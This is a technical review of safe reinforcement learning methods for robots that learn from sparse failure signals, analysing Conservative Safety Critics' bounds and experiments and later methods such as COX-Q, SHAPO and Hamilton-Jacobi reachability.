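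The threshold is also much stricter than the limit it enforces, so the check can reject the ordinary actions of a policy that meets the designer's limit. Suppose the limit is 3 percent and a policy fails in 1 percent of its episodes. Without discounting, an accurate critic would give the policy's first action in an episode an average estimate of 0.01, which is 50 times the threshold of 0.0002. If the failures come around step 250, discounting with γ = 0.99 reduces the estimate to about 0.0008, still four times the threshold.

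The strictness comes from a shortcut in the proof. The proof requires a limit on the *advantage* of an action, A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s), which measures how much riskier the action is than the policy's average choice in the same state. The algorithm limits Q_C instead, which also limits the advantage because V_C cannot be negative. But this penalises an action for all of the policy's existing risk, including risk that no action in that state could remove.

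There may be no simple formula for setting the threshold. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary bellman operator* (2024) argues that, in conventional safety critics, the threshold and the discount factor needed for a safe policy are not related in a straightforward way. In its test on an inverted pendulum, a discounted critic of a different design was completely safe only at its most cautious thresholds, which left the agent little freedom to explore.

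### Changing the policy in small steps

The policy update looks for more reward without exceeding the failure limit. Its prediction of the new policy's failure probability starts from the recorded rate and adds the expected change:

$$\hat V_C + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{old}},\,a\sim\pi_{\text{new}}}\big[\hat A_C(s,a)\big] \le \chi,$$

where Â_C is the advantage according to the pessimistic critic. CPO makes the same kind of prediction, but with an ordinary estimate of the advantage.

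CSC enforces this limit with a Lagrange multiplier λ. The policy maximises its reward advantage minus λ/(1 − γ) times Â_C. With γ = 0.99, an action whose estimated failure probability is 0.01 above the state's average incurs a penalty of λ × 100 × 0.01 = λ. As in Tessler and colleagues' method, λ should rise while predicted failures exceed the limit.

The update rule that Bharadhwaj and colleagues print subtracts the predicted excess from λ, so breaking the limit lowers the penalty for failures. Their objective requires adding the excess instead. This could be a misprint that never affected the code, but their analysis of learning speed also relies on λ decreasing throughout training.

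The limit on policy change comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm that caps the KL divergence between the old and new policies. As a practical approximation, the algorithm caps the average divergence over visited states rather than the divergence in every state. CSC also caps the average, with δ = 0.01. After computing an update, it measures the divergence and shrinks the step if the divergence is above δ. If 20 attempts don't bring the divergence under the limit, CSC keeps the old policy.

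An average divergence of 0.01 allows the two policies to differ in at most about 7 percent of their choices, or as many as 35 actions in an episode of 500 steps. The average can also hide a large change in a few states. For example, a robot is seldom about to tip over, so even a drastic change in what it does at that point adds little to the average.

### What the failure bound guarantees

Theorem 1 of Bharadhwaj and colleagues concerns the policy that comes out of each update. With probability at least 1 − ω, its chance of failure per episode satisfies

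$$V_C^{\text{new}} \le \chi - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \zeta.$$

The first term is the designer's limit. ζ is the error from measuring the failure rate on a finite number of episodes. In Theorem 1 this error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for N samples, but a later proof in the same paper uses the more usual 1/√N. Δ is the critic's average overestimate of the advantage. The term with δ is the overshoot from the CPO bound, where ε_C is the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the state where that average is largest.

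Pessimism therefore has a precise role in the theory. The overshoot term allows for the failures that a changed policy might add, and the Δ term has to cancel it. The new policy respects the limit if

$$\Delta > \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{1-\gamma} + (1-\gamma)\,\zeta.$$

Since ε_C depends on a policy that does not exist before the update, Bharadhwaj and colleagues replace it with its worst case, which they put at 2. They do not evaluate the resulting condition at their own settings, but the calculation is short. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and ignoring the sampling error,

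$$\Delta > \frac{2\sqrt{0.02}\times 0.99}{0.01} \approx 28.$$

The critic in this algorithm cannot overestimate by that much. Its estimates are probabilities, so an advantage lies between −1 and 1, and the estimated advantage can exceed the true one by at most 2. The condition requires 14 times that. The worst case for ε_C is slightly too pessimistic, because an advantage cannot exceed 1, but correcting this only lowers the required overestimate to 14, which is still seven times the maximum.

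A smaller δ would help. For the original condition to hold with Δ = 2, √(2δ) has to be less than 0.01/0.99, so δ has to be below about 0.00005, which is about 1/200 of the value used in the experiments. Even this assumes a critic that is as wrong as possible, which would make it useless for telling safe actions from dangerous ones. With a more plausible overestimate of 0.1, δ would have to be below about 0.00000013.

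The paper proposes raising α as the remedy. Its appendix derives a minimum α that grows as the divergence between successive policies shrinks. For two similar policies, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence, or 0.02 when the KL divergence is at its limit δ. Substituting this value into the appendix formula gives a minimum α of about 1,400, whereas the experiments used 0.5.

Such a large α would also stop the algorithm from working because, as Bharadhwaj and colleagues recognise, no action passes the check if the critic greatly overestimates danger. The conflict is sharper than they suggest, since the theorem relies on a large overestimate for the same actions that the check permits only when their estimates are at most 0.0003. A true failure probability can't be below 0, so the critic can overestimate the danger of a permitted action by at most 0.0003. The advantage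 can be overestimated by more than that only if the critic underestimates the risk of the state as a whole.

A modest overestimate can satisfy the theorem's condition if no update changes the risk much in any state. Without assuming the worst case, the condition at these settings is roughly Δ > 14 × ε_C, so if ε_C were 0.001, an overestimate of about 0.014 would be enough. But ε_C is a maximum over all states, including those where one wrong action means a fall. If the new policy's choices in a single such state raise the failure probability by 0.2, the condition requires an overestimate of 2.8, which is again impossible.

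Methods in this family routinely train with larger steps than their theory permits. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge that the update with a full guarantee would take steps too small to be practical, and they proposed CPO as an approximation to it. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which aims to limit the cost in each state with high probability, loosens its theoretical coefficients for the same reason. For Conservative Safety Critics, the guarantee "throughout training" gives no meaningful numerical bound at the settings in the paper, so the algorithm's safety there has to be judged by experiment.

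Bharadhwaj and colleagues concede part of this in their appendix, where they state that the guarantee fails early in training, when the critic is still inaccurate and the agent gives up after 100 draws. They add that their experiments show the guarantee holding for most of training. But the experiments can only show that the measured failure rate stayed under χ, and that result doesn't depend on the theorem. The early stages are also the ones that matter for a robot that breaks on its first fall.

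### Learning speed and the total number of failures

Theorem 2 addresses what safety costs in reward. After T updates with learning rate η, the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward of the current policy is at most

$$\frac{\log|\mathcal{A}|}{\eta T} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2 T} + \Big(2-\chi-\frac{2\Delta}{1-\gamma}+2\zeta\Big)\frac{\sum_{t}\lambda^{(t)}}{\eta T},$$

where |𝒜| is the number of actions and λ^(t) is the multiplier at update t. The first two terms also appear in the bound for learning without a safety limit, and they shrink in proportion to 1/T. With γ = 0.99, the second is 10,000/T. The third term is the price of the constraint.

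Bharadhwaj and colleagues conclude that the constraint does not severely slow learning. Their argument depends on the sum of the multipliers staying bounded as training continues. They infer this from the claim that λ always decreases, but a decreasing sequence can have an unbounded sum. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1 and stays there, the sum grows in proportion to T, and the third term never disappears. Once the sign of the update is corrected, λ also rises whenever the policy is too risky, so it need not decrease.

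The paper's appendix notes that with γ = 0.99 and χ = 0.05, the third term becomes negative for any δ above 0.00000001, which would mean that the agent learns faster with a safety limit than without one. This follows only if Δ exceeds the required minimum, which it cannot do at δ = 0.01. In the paper's experiments, stricter limits slowed learning. The theorem also assumes a finite set of actions, but a robot's joint commands vary continuously.

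Theorem 3 bounds the expected total number of failures rather than the failure rate. If the designer shrinks the limit in proportion to 1/√t at update t, this total grows no faster than √(|S||A|T) after T transitions, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Four times as much training doubles the bound, so the number of failures per episode falls towards zero.

How long that takes depends on a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. Suppose the constant is 1 and the agent has 28,224 state-action pairs, like the simulated robot that Castellano and colleagues trained to cross a room. An agent can fail at most once per episode, so the bound excludes nothing until it drops below one failure per episode. With episodes of 500 steps, that takes about 7 billion transitions, or 14 million episodes.

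The proof also discards the Δ and δ terms from Theorem 1. This step is valid only if Δ is large enough to cancel the overshoot. Otherwise the overshoot adds a fixed amount in every episode, and the bound on the total grows linearly with the number of episodes. In the main text, Bharadhwaj and colleagues list the lack of a provable bound on the number of failures as a limitation, which is a fairer description than Theorem 3.

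### Five simulated tasks

All the experiments took place in simulation, in episodes of 500 steps. Apart from the task reward, the agent received only the failure signal.

| Task | Catastrophic failure |
|---|---|
| Steer a point to a goal on a plane with traps | The agent has spent 25 steps of the episode inside traps |
| Drive a car with two independently controlled front wheels to a goal, avoiding traps | The same |
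| Push an upright block across a table with a Franka Panda robot arm | The block topples |
| Push a block to a goal with the same arm | The centre of the block leaves a rectangle of 15 by 35 cm |
| Walk as fast as possible with the Laikago, a four-legged robot | The robot falls |

The tasks differ in how soon the failure signal follows the actions that cause it. When a block topples, the signal comes within moments of the bad push. In the trap tasks, the agent can drive through a trap 24 times without any signal before one more step ends the episode, so the critic has to learn that the earlier steps contributed.

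Bharadhwaj and colleagues compared CSC with three other methods. The first was CPO. The second was trust region policy optimisation with no safety constraint, which they chose as the unconstrained baseline because it learned slightly faster and failed slightly less on the point task than a popular alternative. The third, Q-ensembles, trained 20 safety critics and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. They adapted it from *Leave No Trace*, a method in which the agent also learns to return to its starting state. Q-ensembles is the most informative comparison because, like CSC, it screens actions with a learned estimate, and it differs mainly in how it allows for error.

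The task was harder for CPO here than in its original experiments, where it received a cost at every step in an unsafe region instead of a single cost of 1 after a failure.

### Fewer failures, though not at the beginning

CSC had fewer failures per episode than all three rivals. In the paper's introduction, Bharadhwaj and colleagues report a reduction of up to 50 percent compared with earlier safe exploration methods, but they plot the results for each task as curves and do not tabulate the totals. CPO and Q-ensembles also eventually reached failure rates near zero, so CSC's advantage came from getting there sooner. Its task reward was similar to or better than that of the other methods, including the one without any safety constraint.

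These results come from four runs per method. In four of the five tasks, t-tests against Q-ensembles gave p-values between 0.001 and 0.01, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but four runs are few to estimate its size. The failure limit χ is reported as 0.03 in the main results, which cover four tasks, but as 0.05 in the appendix version, which adds the fifth.

In a further experiment that varied χ, stricter limits led to fewer failures in every task, but the reward rose more slowly. A designer can therefore use χ to trade learning speed for safety, but it does not cap failures from the start of training. Even with χ = 0, there were "quite a few failures", which Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute mainly to the critic's errors early in training. The threshold formula suggests a related cause. With χ = 0, ε can never be above 0, so a critic that assigns even a slight risk to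 every action rejects them all, and the agent takes rejected actions throughout.

The failure rate dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes. At 500 steps each, that is up to 250,000 steps, or about 83 minutes for a robot that acts 50 times a second. This delay is harmless in simulation, but a physical robot that failed in 10 percent of those episodes would fall about 50 times before its failure rate dropped below the limit.

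Strict limits can also prevent an agent from learning its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), an agent trained with CPO failed less as the cost limit fell, but at a limit of 0.01 it learned nothing about the task and stayed still. *Safe But Not Sorry*, by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, starts from the problem of excessive caution in safety critics.

The experiments do not show how much of the improvement comes from the pessimistic term. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried α at 0.05, 0.5 and 5, and performance was almost the same with all three. In the braking example, those values would put the estimate for swerving at 0.15, 0.6 and the cap of 1. If pessimism produced most of the improvement, a hundredfold change in its strength should have had a visible effect. Perhaps even the smallest value is sufficient, or perhaps most of the benefit comes from screening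 actions with any reasonable critic. A run with α = 0, which was not among the values tried, would separate these explanations. The comparison with Q-ensembles suggests that the type of critic matters, but an ensemble of 20 differs from a single pessimistic critic in more than how cautious it is.

### Help beyond the failure signal

Two additional experiments with the car gave the learners more information. In one, Bharadhwaj and colleagues placed 1,000 transitions, only two full episodes' worth, in the replay buffer before training. Each was marked safe or unsafe according to whether the car was inside a trap. Every method then had fewer failures, and CSC improved the most.

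The labels give the critic more information than early failures would have, because they mark dangerous places before any harm has occurred. Being inside a trap is not itself a failure in this task, since the car survives its first 24 steps there. Producing the labels requires someone who knows where the traps are. Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that manual marking takes effort, which is why they kept the number of labels small. The result is good evidence that a little prior knowledge helps a pessimistic critic a lot, though only for one task.

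In the other experiment, the car received a penalty at every step inside a trap, so the critic could learn from near misses as well as failures. Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe this setting as strictly easier than the one with a binary signal. CSC again failed much less often than the other methods, which partly answers the concern that CPO did worse only because its signal was too sparse.

The walking task instead needed a ready-made standing controller, from which every method started. The comparison between methods is still fair because they all had this advantage, but the result does not show that an agent can learn to walk with few falls from a failure signal alone. Any falls that the robot needed to learn to stand happened before counting began, and those are the hardest for an untrained robot to avoid.

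A standing controller also makes the critic easier to train. An untrained policy falls in nearly every episode, so the failure rate stays above χ, the threshold stays negative, and the critic's training data contain few examples of long survival to compare with the falls. A robot that starts with a standing controller produces both kinds of episode. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their approach will fail without additional assumptions when a task is hard to solve, for instance because the agent struggles to stay stable. They suggest starting with simpler tasks, where safety is easier to achieve, and gradually moving to harder ones.

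## Later attempts to fix overcautious and overconfident safety estimates

A safety critic can rate an action as safe because it has no record of that action failing, or it can rate everything near an early failure as dangerous. Conservative Safety Critics guards against overconfidence by raising its estimates of the probability of failure, which makes excessive caution more likely. Several later methods try to reduce one error without increasing the other.

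### Why excessive caution lasts

An overconfident agent takes the unsafe action, fails, and then raises its estimate of the risk. Excessive caution, however, persists because an agent that avoids an action collects no data that could show the action is safe.

Suppose an agent tracks how often an action has led to failure and permanently drops the action once the average exceeds 3 percent. A single failure in the first 33 tries is enough for the agent to drop it. An action that fails 1 percent of the time, well within the limit, therefore has a 28 percent chance of being dropped in those tries. An action that fails 10 percent of the time is dropped in at least 97 percent of cases. Almost all the wrong estimates that remain are too high.

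*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* shows the same trap on a small grid island, where stepping into water ends the episode with a penalty and only the goal gives a reward. An agent that saw a picture of the grid soon gave every cell a similarly low value. It moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until the episode timed out after 100 steps, and did not reliably reach the goal. A second agent also received the true distance to the nearest water. It gave low values to cells beside the water and high values to cells three steps away, and learned to reach the goal.

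This agent had a penalty in its reward rather than a safety critic, but the mechanism is the same. The experiment gives stronger evidence of the problem than of a cure, because a learner with only a failure signal doesn't have access to its distance to water. Resetting the agent during training, a known remedy for relying too heavily on early experience, caused many more failures and improved performance only slightly.

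### Telling the policy how close danger is

The method in that paper replaces the true distance with a learned one. Its *steps-to-cost model* takes a state s and outputs S_t(s), the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state in exactly t steps, up to a horizon of 40 or 80 steps. When an episode ends, every state in it receives a label n(s), the number of actions the agent took from there before it reached an unsafe state. If it never reached one, the label is the full horizon. Training minimises

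$$L(s) = -\log S_{n(s)}(s),$$

which raises the probability that the model gives to what actually happened. A single fall provides labels for all 40 states before it, whereas a one-step update of a safety critic changes only the last.

The policy receives the model's output as extra inputs. With the steps grouped in fours, a horizon of 40 adds ten numbers to the state. The model does not block any action, so the policy can still approach danger when the reward is high enough, and the resulting data can correct the model.

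The model learns from recent episodes under a mixture of policies. CPO did not improve when the extra input was instead the failure probability under the current policy, which is what a safety critic estimates. A distribution over steps learned only from the current policy's episodes helped, but less than one learned from the mixture.

In the most relevant test, a simulated robot hand turns a pen to a target orientation. The failure is dropping the pen, which can happen only once per episode. The table shows averages over five runs for CPO and three other constrained methods, each with and without the steps-to-cost inputs.

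| Base method | Drops during training | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6,667 → 4,797 | 4,154 → 7,176 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,629 → 5,311 | 4,809 → 5,963 |
| Sauté RL | 9,100 → 6,316 | 3,831 → 4,094 |
| CRPO | 5,752 → 4,626 | 7,893 → 8,800 |

Drops decreased by 20 to 31 percent and returns rose in all four cases, but the returns varied so much between runs that the smaller gains could be due to chance. On three simulated walking robots, where a fall is the failure, the extra inputs improved either safety or reward in every comparison. These results are relevant to learning from a sparse signal, but the cost limit was loose. The policies learned nothing about the task at a limit of 0, so the experiments used 0.1, which allows a failure in one out of ten episodes.

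Other tests used costs that can recur within an episode. In a navigation task from Safety Gym, a benchmark where entering hazardous regions incurs a cost, CPO's average cost fell from 1.61 to 1.49 per 100 steps. That is a 7 percent drop, but the paper reports 20 percent. The 20 percent figure matches the drop in cost above 1 per 100 steps, which is the task's limit if episodes last 1,000 steps. Conservative Safety Critics kept costs down in the same benchmark but earned less reward. It learned faster when the steps-to-cost inputs were added.

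At the start of a long one-way track that ends in a crash, the agent is already in an irrecoverable state, but the model classifies that state as safe because the crash is too many steps away to fall within its fixed horizon. A heavily discounted safety critic makes the same mistake, also because the crash is too far away.

### Caution where the critic is uncertain

Bethell and colleagues keep a pessimistic critic but vary the strength of the pessimism. Their *Uncertain Safety Critic* measures how unfamiliar each stored state and action are:

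$$u(s,a) = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \kappa I\Big)^{-1} g.$$

Here g is the gradient of the critic's estimate for (s, a) with respect to the critic's parameters, the g_i are the corresponding gradients for the other samples in the batch, and κ is a small constant. u is low when many other samples have gradients in the same direction as g. With κ = 1 and gradients of length 1, u is about 0.01 if 100 other samples share the direction of g, and 1 if none do.

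The weight on the pessimistic term is log(1 + u), doubled if the estimated cost is above the batch average. In the example, the unfamiliar sample gets about 70 times the weight of the familiar one. Conservative Safety Critics uses the same weight α everywhere.

The sign of the pessimistic term is puzzling. As printed, minimising the loss lowers the estimated cost of randomly drawn actions and raises that of recorded ones. This suits a reward critic, but in a cost critic it makes untried actions look safer. The formula may contain a misprint, or the method may work mainly by raising the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions already in the data.

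A further step moves the critic's most uncertain estimates towards its confident estimates for similar state-action pairs. This assumes that similar states and actions have similar costs. At the edge of a cliff, for example, where one more step can change the outcome from safe to unsafe, the adjustment could make an estimate less accurate.

The six test tasks all add up costs over an episode, and Bethell and colleagues do not describe a failure that ends one, so the results provide little evidence about learning from a sparse failure signal. They highlight a reduction in violations of about 40 percent and give one example, a task in which a car must press buttons. The average cost in that task was 9.50 for an agent without constraints and 6.01 for the Uncertain Safety Critic, but the conservative critic's was lower, at 5.57. The Uncertain Safety Critic's average cost exceeded the stated limit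 in four of the six tasks.

The gain in reward is more convincing. In the button task the new critic earned 6.38, compared with 5.48 for the conservative one. It earned more in four of the six tasks and had lower costs in five. Bethell and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the estimates. When they compared each critic's map of costs with the true one, the gradient error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for an ordinary critic and 0.10 for theirs. But the conservative critic was best at separating safe places from unsafe ones. Gradients matter a lot in this experiment because the agents' policies follow the slope of the critic's estimates. The original algorithm screens sampled actions against a threshold, so separating safe from unsafe matters more there.

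### Exploring within a cost budget

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) addresses the overconfidence of learners that reuse old data, which tend to underestimate costs. Its algorithm, COX-Q, changes both the critic and how the agent explores.

A *quantile critic* predicts a spread of possible total costs instead of one average. COX-Q uses five of these critics, each with 25 or 32 quantiles, and makes the estimate cautious by either discarding the lowest quantiles or averaging only the upper half. If the chance of any cost is below one half, the lower quantiles are all 0, so averaging the upper half exactly doubles the estimate, regardless of how much data there is. COX-Q accounts separately for disagreement among its critics. Quantile critics can also miss very rare failures. The highest of 32 quantiles is the cost that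 is not exceeded 98.4 percent of the time, so a critic that fitted its quantiles exactly would predict zero cost for an action that fails 1 percent of the time.

To explore, the agent shifts its action in a direction that might bring more reward. COX-Q limits the length η of that shift. Let d be the cost limit, Q̂ the predicted cost, and s the predicted rise in cost per unit of shift. When s is positive and some of the budget remains, the permitted length is

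$$\eta^* = \min\Big(\eta,\ \frac{d-\hat Q}{s}\Big).$$

With a limit of 10, a predicted cost of 8 and s = 4, the shift can be at most 0.5. If the predicted cost is already above the limit, COX-Q allows no shift that would raise that cost.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that this rule assumes accurate cost estimates and does not control costs well early in training, when the critics lack data. Conservative Safety Critics has the same weakness.

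The clearest success came in tasks where simulated robots must run without exceeding a speed limit. COX-Q kept costs near or below the budget for most of training. But every step above the limit has a cost of 1, so the signal is immediate and frequent. A fall ends the episode and carries no cost, so these results do not show whether COX-Q prevents falls.

In navigation tasks with scattered hazards, the exploration rule made hardly any difference. Reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10 percent of the first 200,000 steps, and the critics underestimated costs early in training, so the agents exceeded the limit. Li and colleagues conclude that underestimated cost, rather than exploration, is the main bottleneck when costs are sparse.

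The COX-Q driving experiment comes closest to using a failure signal. A collision or leaving the road adds a cost of 10 and ends the episode. The table compares COX-Q with CAL, an earlier method that also uses pessimistic cost estimates.

| Scenario | Unsafe events in training (CAL / COX-Q) | Unsafe endings in 2,000 test drives (CAL / COX-Q) |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 1,544 / 1,665 | 193 / 103 |
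| Intersection | 739 / 1,123 | 24 / 14 |
| T-junction | 1,675 / 1,794 | 36 / 21 |

In all three scenarios, COX-Q produced the safer driver but crashed more often while learning. The crash counts come from one training run per method and leave out the first 5,120 steps. Each crash had a cost of 10, so the cost limit of 0.01 allowed one crash in 1,000 drives. COX-Q's best result, at the intersection, was seven crashes in 1,000 drives.

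A third method in this comparison, TQC-ORAC, was too cautious in traffic. When overtaking, it had 97 collisions in the 2,000 test drives, about as many as COX-Q's 99, but it also ran out of time in 887 drives, while COX-Q never ran out of time.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing the crash signal with a measure of danger at every step, such as the time left before a collision. The agent learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than with the crash signal. They suggest that such measures cover only certain kinds of accident and so restrict what the agent explores. They give no figures, but the result is a counterexample to the assumption that more frequent safety signals are always better.

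### Pessimism in the policy update

The methods above all estimate danger with a separate model. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, put the pessimism into the policy update itself. At each update, their algorithm does the following:

1. It computes the direction in which changing the policy's parameters would most improve performance, counting both reward and cost.
2. It moves a small distance the opposite way, to a nearby policy that should perform worse. A limit δ_down on the KL divergence keeps the two policies similar.
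3. It computes the direction of improvement again from the worse policy.
4. It returns to the original policy and updates it in this new direction.

Mani and colleagues work out the effect for a policy that draws its action from a normal distribution. Let a > 0 be the distance of an action from the policy's average, in standard deviations, and A its advantage, which is negative if the action turned out badly. An ordinary update is proportional to A·a. The pessimistic one is proportional to

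$$A\,(a\mp\rho)\,\exp\Big(\frac{a^2-(a\mp\rho)^2}{2}\Big), \qquad \rho=\sqrt{2\,\delta_{\text{down}}},$$

with the minus sign for bad actions and the plus sign for good ones. With ρ = 0.1, a bad action three standard deviations out has 30 percent more influence than usual, and an equally rare good action has 24 percent less. At one standard deviation the change is only 1 percent. The agent thus learns more from a rare mistake than from a rare success.

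The illustration uses a larger ρ than the experiments did. The setting that most often worked best in them was δ_down = 0.0001, which gives ρ ≈ 0.014 and a change of about 4 percent for the same rare actions. The effect may be larger in the real policies because they have many parameters, but this analysis alone does not explain a big drop in failures. The method also does not protect against actions the agent has never tried.

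With a fixed δ_down, the method becomes more pessimistic as data accumulate. By Mani and colleagues' formula, it plans for a policy at about the 33rd percentile of plausible performance after 1,000 independent samples, and at the 5th after 13,500. They prefer to increase pessimism gradually because strong pessimism at the start would suppress exploration, but this leaves the agent least protected early on, when failures are most frequent.

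Two of the four main tests bear directly on sparse failures because they count falls by simulated walking robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2d. Over five runs per method, adding SHAPO to existing algorithms reduced the total number of falls, improved the reward, or both. Mani and colleagues report these results mainly as plots, but they note that the 95th percentile of cost per episode stayed near 1 for Walker2d. Since an episode can contain only one fall, more than 5 percent of episodes still ended in a fall. The other two tests are Safety Gym tasks with recurring costs.

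Another experiment removed the cost signal, so a fall only ended the episode and cut off later rewards. SHAPO still reduced falls and sped up learning for Ant and Walker2d, but it made little difference for HalfCheetah, a simulated robot whose episodes never end early. This is good evidence that the method can learn from an early ending even when that ending isn't labelled as a failure.

### Predicting a fall within a fixed time

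In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use a safety critic that predicts whether the robot will get through the next H steps without a terminal event, which is a narrower question than an ordinary safety critic answers. The critic needs no information about danger except when episodes end in failure. They label the states in the H steps before each fall as unsafe, and give less weight to those further from the fall because the robot might still have recovered.

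As falls become rare, a critic can forget earlier examples of them. Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe examples separately and fill 80 percent of each training batch with unsafe ones. This prevents forgetting but inflates the risk estimates. If only 1 percent of the states the robot visits precede a fall, oversampling multiplies the estimated odds of a fall by about 400. Other things being equal, a state with a true risk of 1 in 1,000 would then get an estimate of 28 percent. A designer can use the estimates to rank states by danger, but cannot compare them with a limit on the probability of failure.

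Five critics each make a prediction, and the method gives most weight to the pessimistic ones. A safety filter then adjusts the proposed action a:

$$\tilde a = a + \frac{[\,c - w^\top a\,]_+}{\lVert w\rVert^2 + \sigma^2/\lambda}\; w.$$

The vector w is the direction in which changing the action most improves predicted safety, and c is the minimum value of w·a that keeps predicted safety from falling too quickly. The bracket is 0 if the action already meets this minimum, and the filter then leaves the action unchanged. σ measures how much the five critics' estimates differ, and λ is a constant. A larger σ makes the correction smaller, so the filter intervenes less when the estimates are uncertain. This is the reverse of Bethell and colleagues' policy, though at the published λ of 1,000, σ has little effect unless w is very small.

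In simulation, Ju and colleagues trained a four-legged Unitree Go2 on flat ground and then tested it with pushes, noisy actions and uneven terrain. It completed more episodes than a robot trained without a filter and one with a filter that looks only a single step ahead. Looking 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. At 50 steps the critic was harder to train and became overcautious, which reduced both reward and, in some conditions, success. (The paper's table of settings lists a horizon of 5 steps instead.)

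Ju and colleagues also compared their critic with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor. On flat ground with pushes, their critic gave warning an average of 30 steps before a fall, and SafeFall 12 steps. Their critic mistook 8 percent of unsafe episodes for safe ones, compared with 17 percent for SafeFall, but it raised false alarms in 7 percent of safe episodes, compared with 2 percent. The paper also reports an accuracy of about 62 percent for both predictors, which is inconsistent with error rates this low.

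These results show that labels from terminal failures alone can train a useful fall predictor. Ju and colleagues report success after training but not the number of falls during it, so we can't tell whether learning became safer.

### Fewer failures for the same reward

The pen task and SHAPO's walking robots provide the best evidence that a learner can reduce sparse failures without giving up reward. In both, failures during training fell and reward usually held steady or rose. In the driving experiment, however, the safer final policy came with more crashes during training. Failure counts are also still far too high for real hardware. The best method in the pen task dropped the pen more than 4,600 times, and the most careful driving agent had 739 unsafe events.

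The comparisons also tend to favour the new methods. Mani and colleagues searched for the best values of SHAPO's own two settings but kept their baselines at the settings in published code. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* likewise tuned the horizon, step grouping and learning rate of its model, but ran Conservative Safety Critics with the settings that Bharadhwaj and colleagues had chosen for other tasks in the original paper. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from tuning.

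Li and colleagues modified two of the methods they compared with their own. They updated CAL's networks less often, because the usual rate would have made it overcautious with sparse costs. They also rebuilt ORAC on their own quantile critics after the original proved unstable in the driving tasks.

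## Methods that are told which states are unsafe

If the designer can describe the unsafe states beforehand, the learner may not have to fail at all. Its safety then depends on how accurate and complete that description is.

### A map, a test or a distance

Papers that assume "known unsafe states" can mean any of three things.

| Form | For a robot in a room with walls | What the learner can do with it |
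|---|---|---|
| A map | A floor plan that marks every wall | Plan a route around the walls before it moves |
| A yes-or-no test | A function that takes a position and returns "unsafe" if there is a wall there | Check any position, including one it only predicts |
| A signed distance | The distance to the nearest wall, negative inside the wall | Compare safe positions by how close they are to danger |

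Like a failure signal, the test gives a single yes or no. The agent can apply the test to a state it is still considering, whereas a failure signal covers only states the agent has reached.

All three forms cover only the states that are failures themselves, and the agent must also avoid irrecoverable states. Suppose a car is 10 metres from a wall and heading straight for it at 20 metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by 8 metres per second squared, and it has no room to steer away. Its stopping distance is

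$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{20^2}{2\times 8} = 25 \text{ metres}.$$

The car will hit the wall at about 15 metres per second even under full braking, although it is not in an unsafe state and its signed distance is +10. At that distance, any speed above 12.6 metres per second is irrecoverable. This limit depends on the brakes, so the floor plan does not contain it. The designer needs a model of the car's dynamics to find it, or the car has to learn it.

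### Reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a method from control theory that computes which states are irrecoverable. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, describe it as a formal verification method with many applications to small systems. It needs a model of the dynamics and a function l(s) that is negative in unsafe states, such as a signed distance. The value of a state is the closest the system will come to failure under the best possible policy:

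$$V(s) = \max_\pi \min_{t\ge 0}\, l(s_t).$$

For the car, the best policy is full braking, so V = d − v²/16 at distance d and speed v. From 10 metres away, V is 6 at 8 metres per second, 1 at 12, and −15 at 20, if we assume for the last figure that the car can pass through the wall. A negative value means the car has already failed or cannot avoid failing.

The value satisfies a recursion, as the failure probability does, but it keeps the worst moment instead of adding up costs:

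$$V(s) = \min\big\{\, l(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\big\}.$$

Real systems also face disturbances such as gusts of wind. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard way to handle them, as a game in which an opponent chooses the most harmful disturbance within assumed bounds. If the model is right and real disturbances stay within those bounds, a controller that switches to the best action before V drops below 0 keeps the system safe forever.

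The classical method computes V on a grid of states, which is practical only for small systems. With 100 points per dimension, a grid over the car's distance and speed has 10,000 points. A system with six dimensions needs a trillion, and one with 18 dimensions needs 10³⁶.

Reinforcement learning can estimate V without a grid, but the recursion above is a poor target for learning because it can have many solutions. For a car parked 5 metres from a wall, it becomes V = min{5, V}, which is true of every number up to 5. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, solved this by adding a discount factor:

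$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\, l(s) + \gamma \min\big\{\, l(s),\ \max_a V(s') \,\big\}.$$

The parked car now has only one possible value, 5. More generally, each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates of V to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge on a single answer. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that this property guarantees that temporal-difference learning, the standard way to learn values from experience, converges. Fisac and colleagues checked their learned values against exact solutions and then learned safe sets for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

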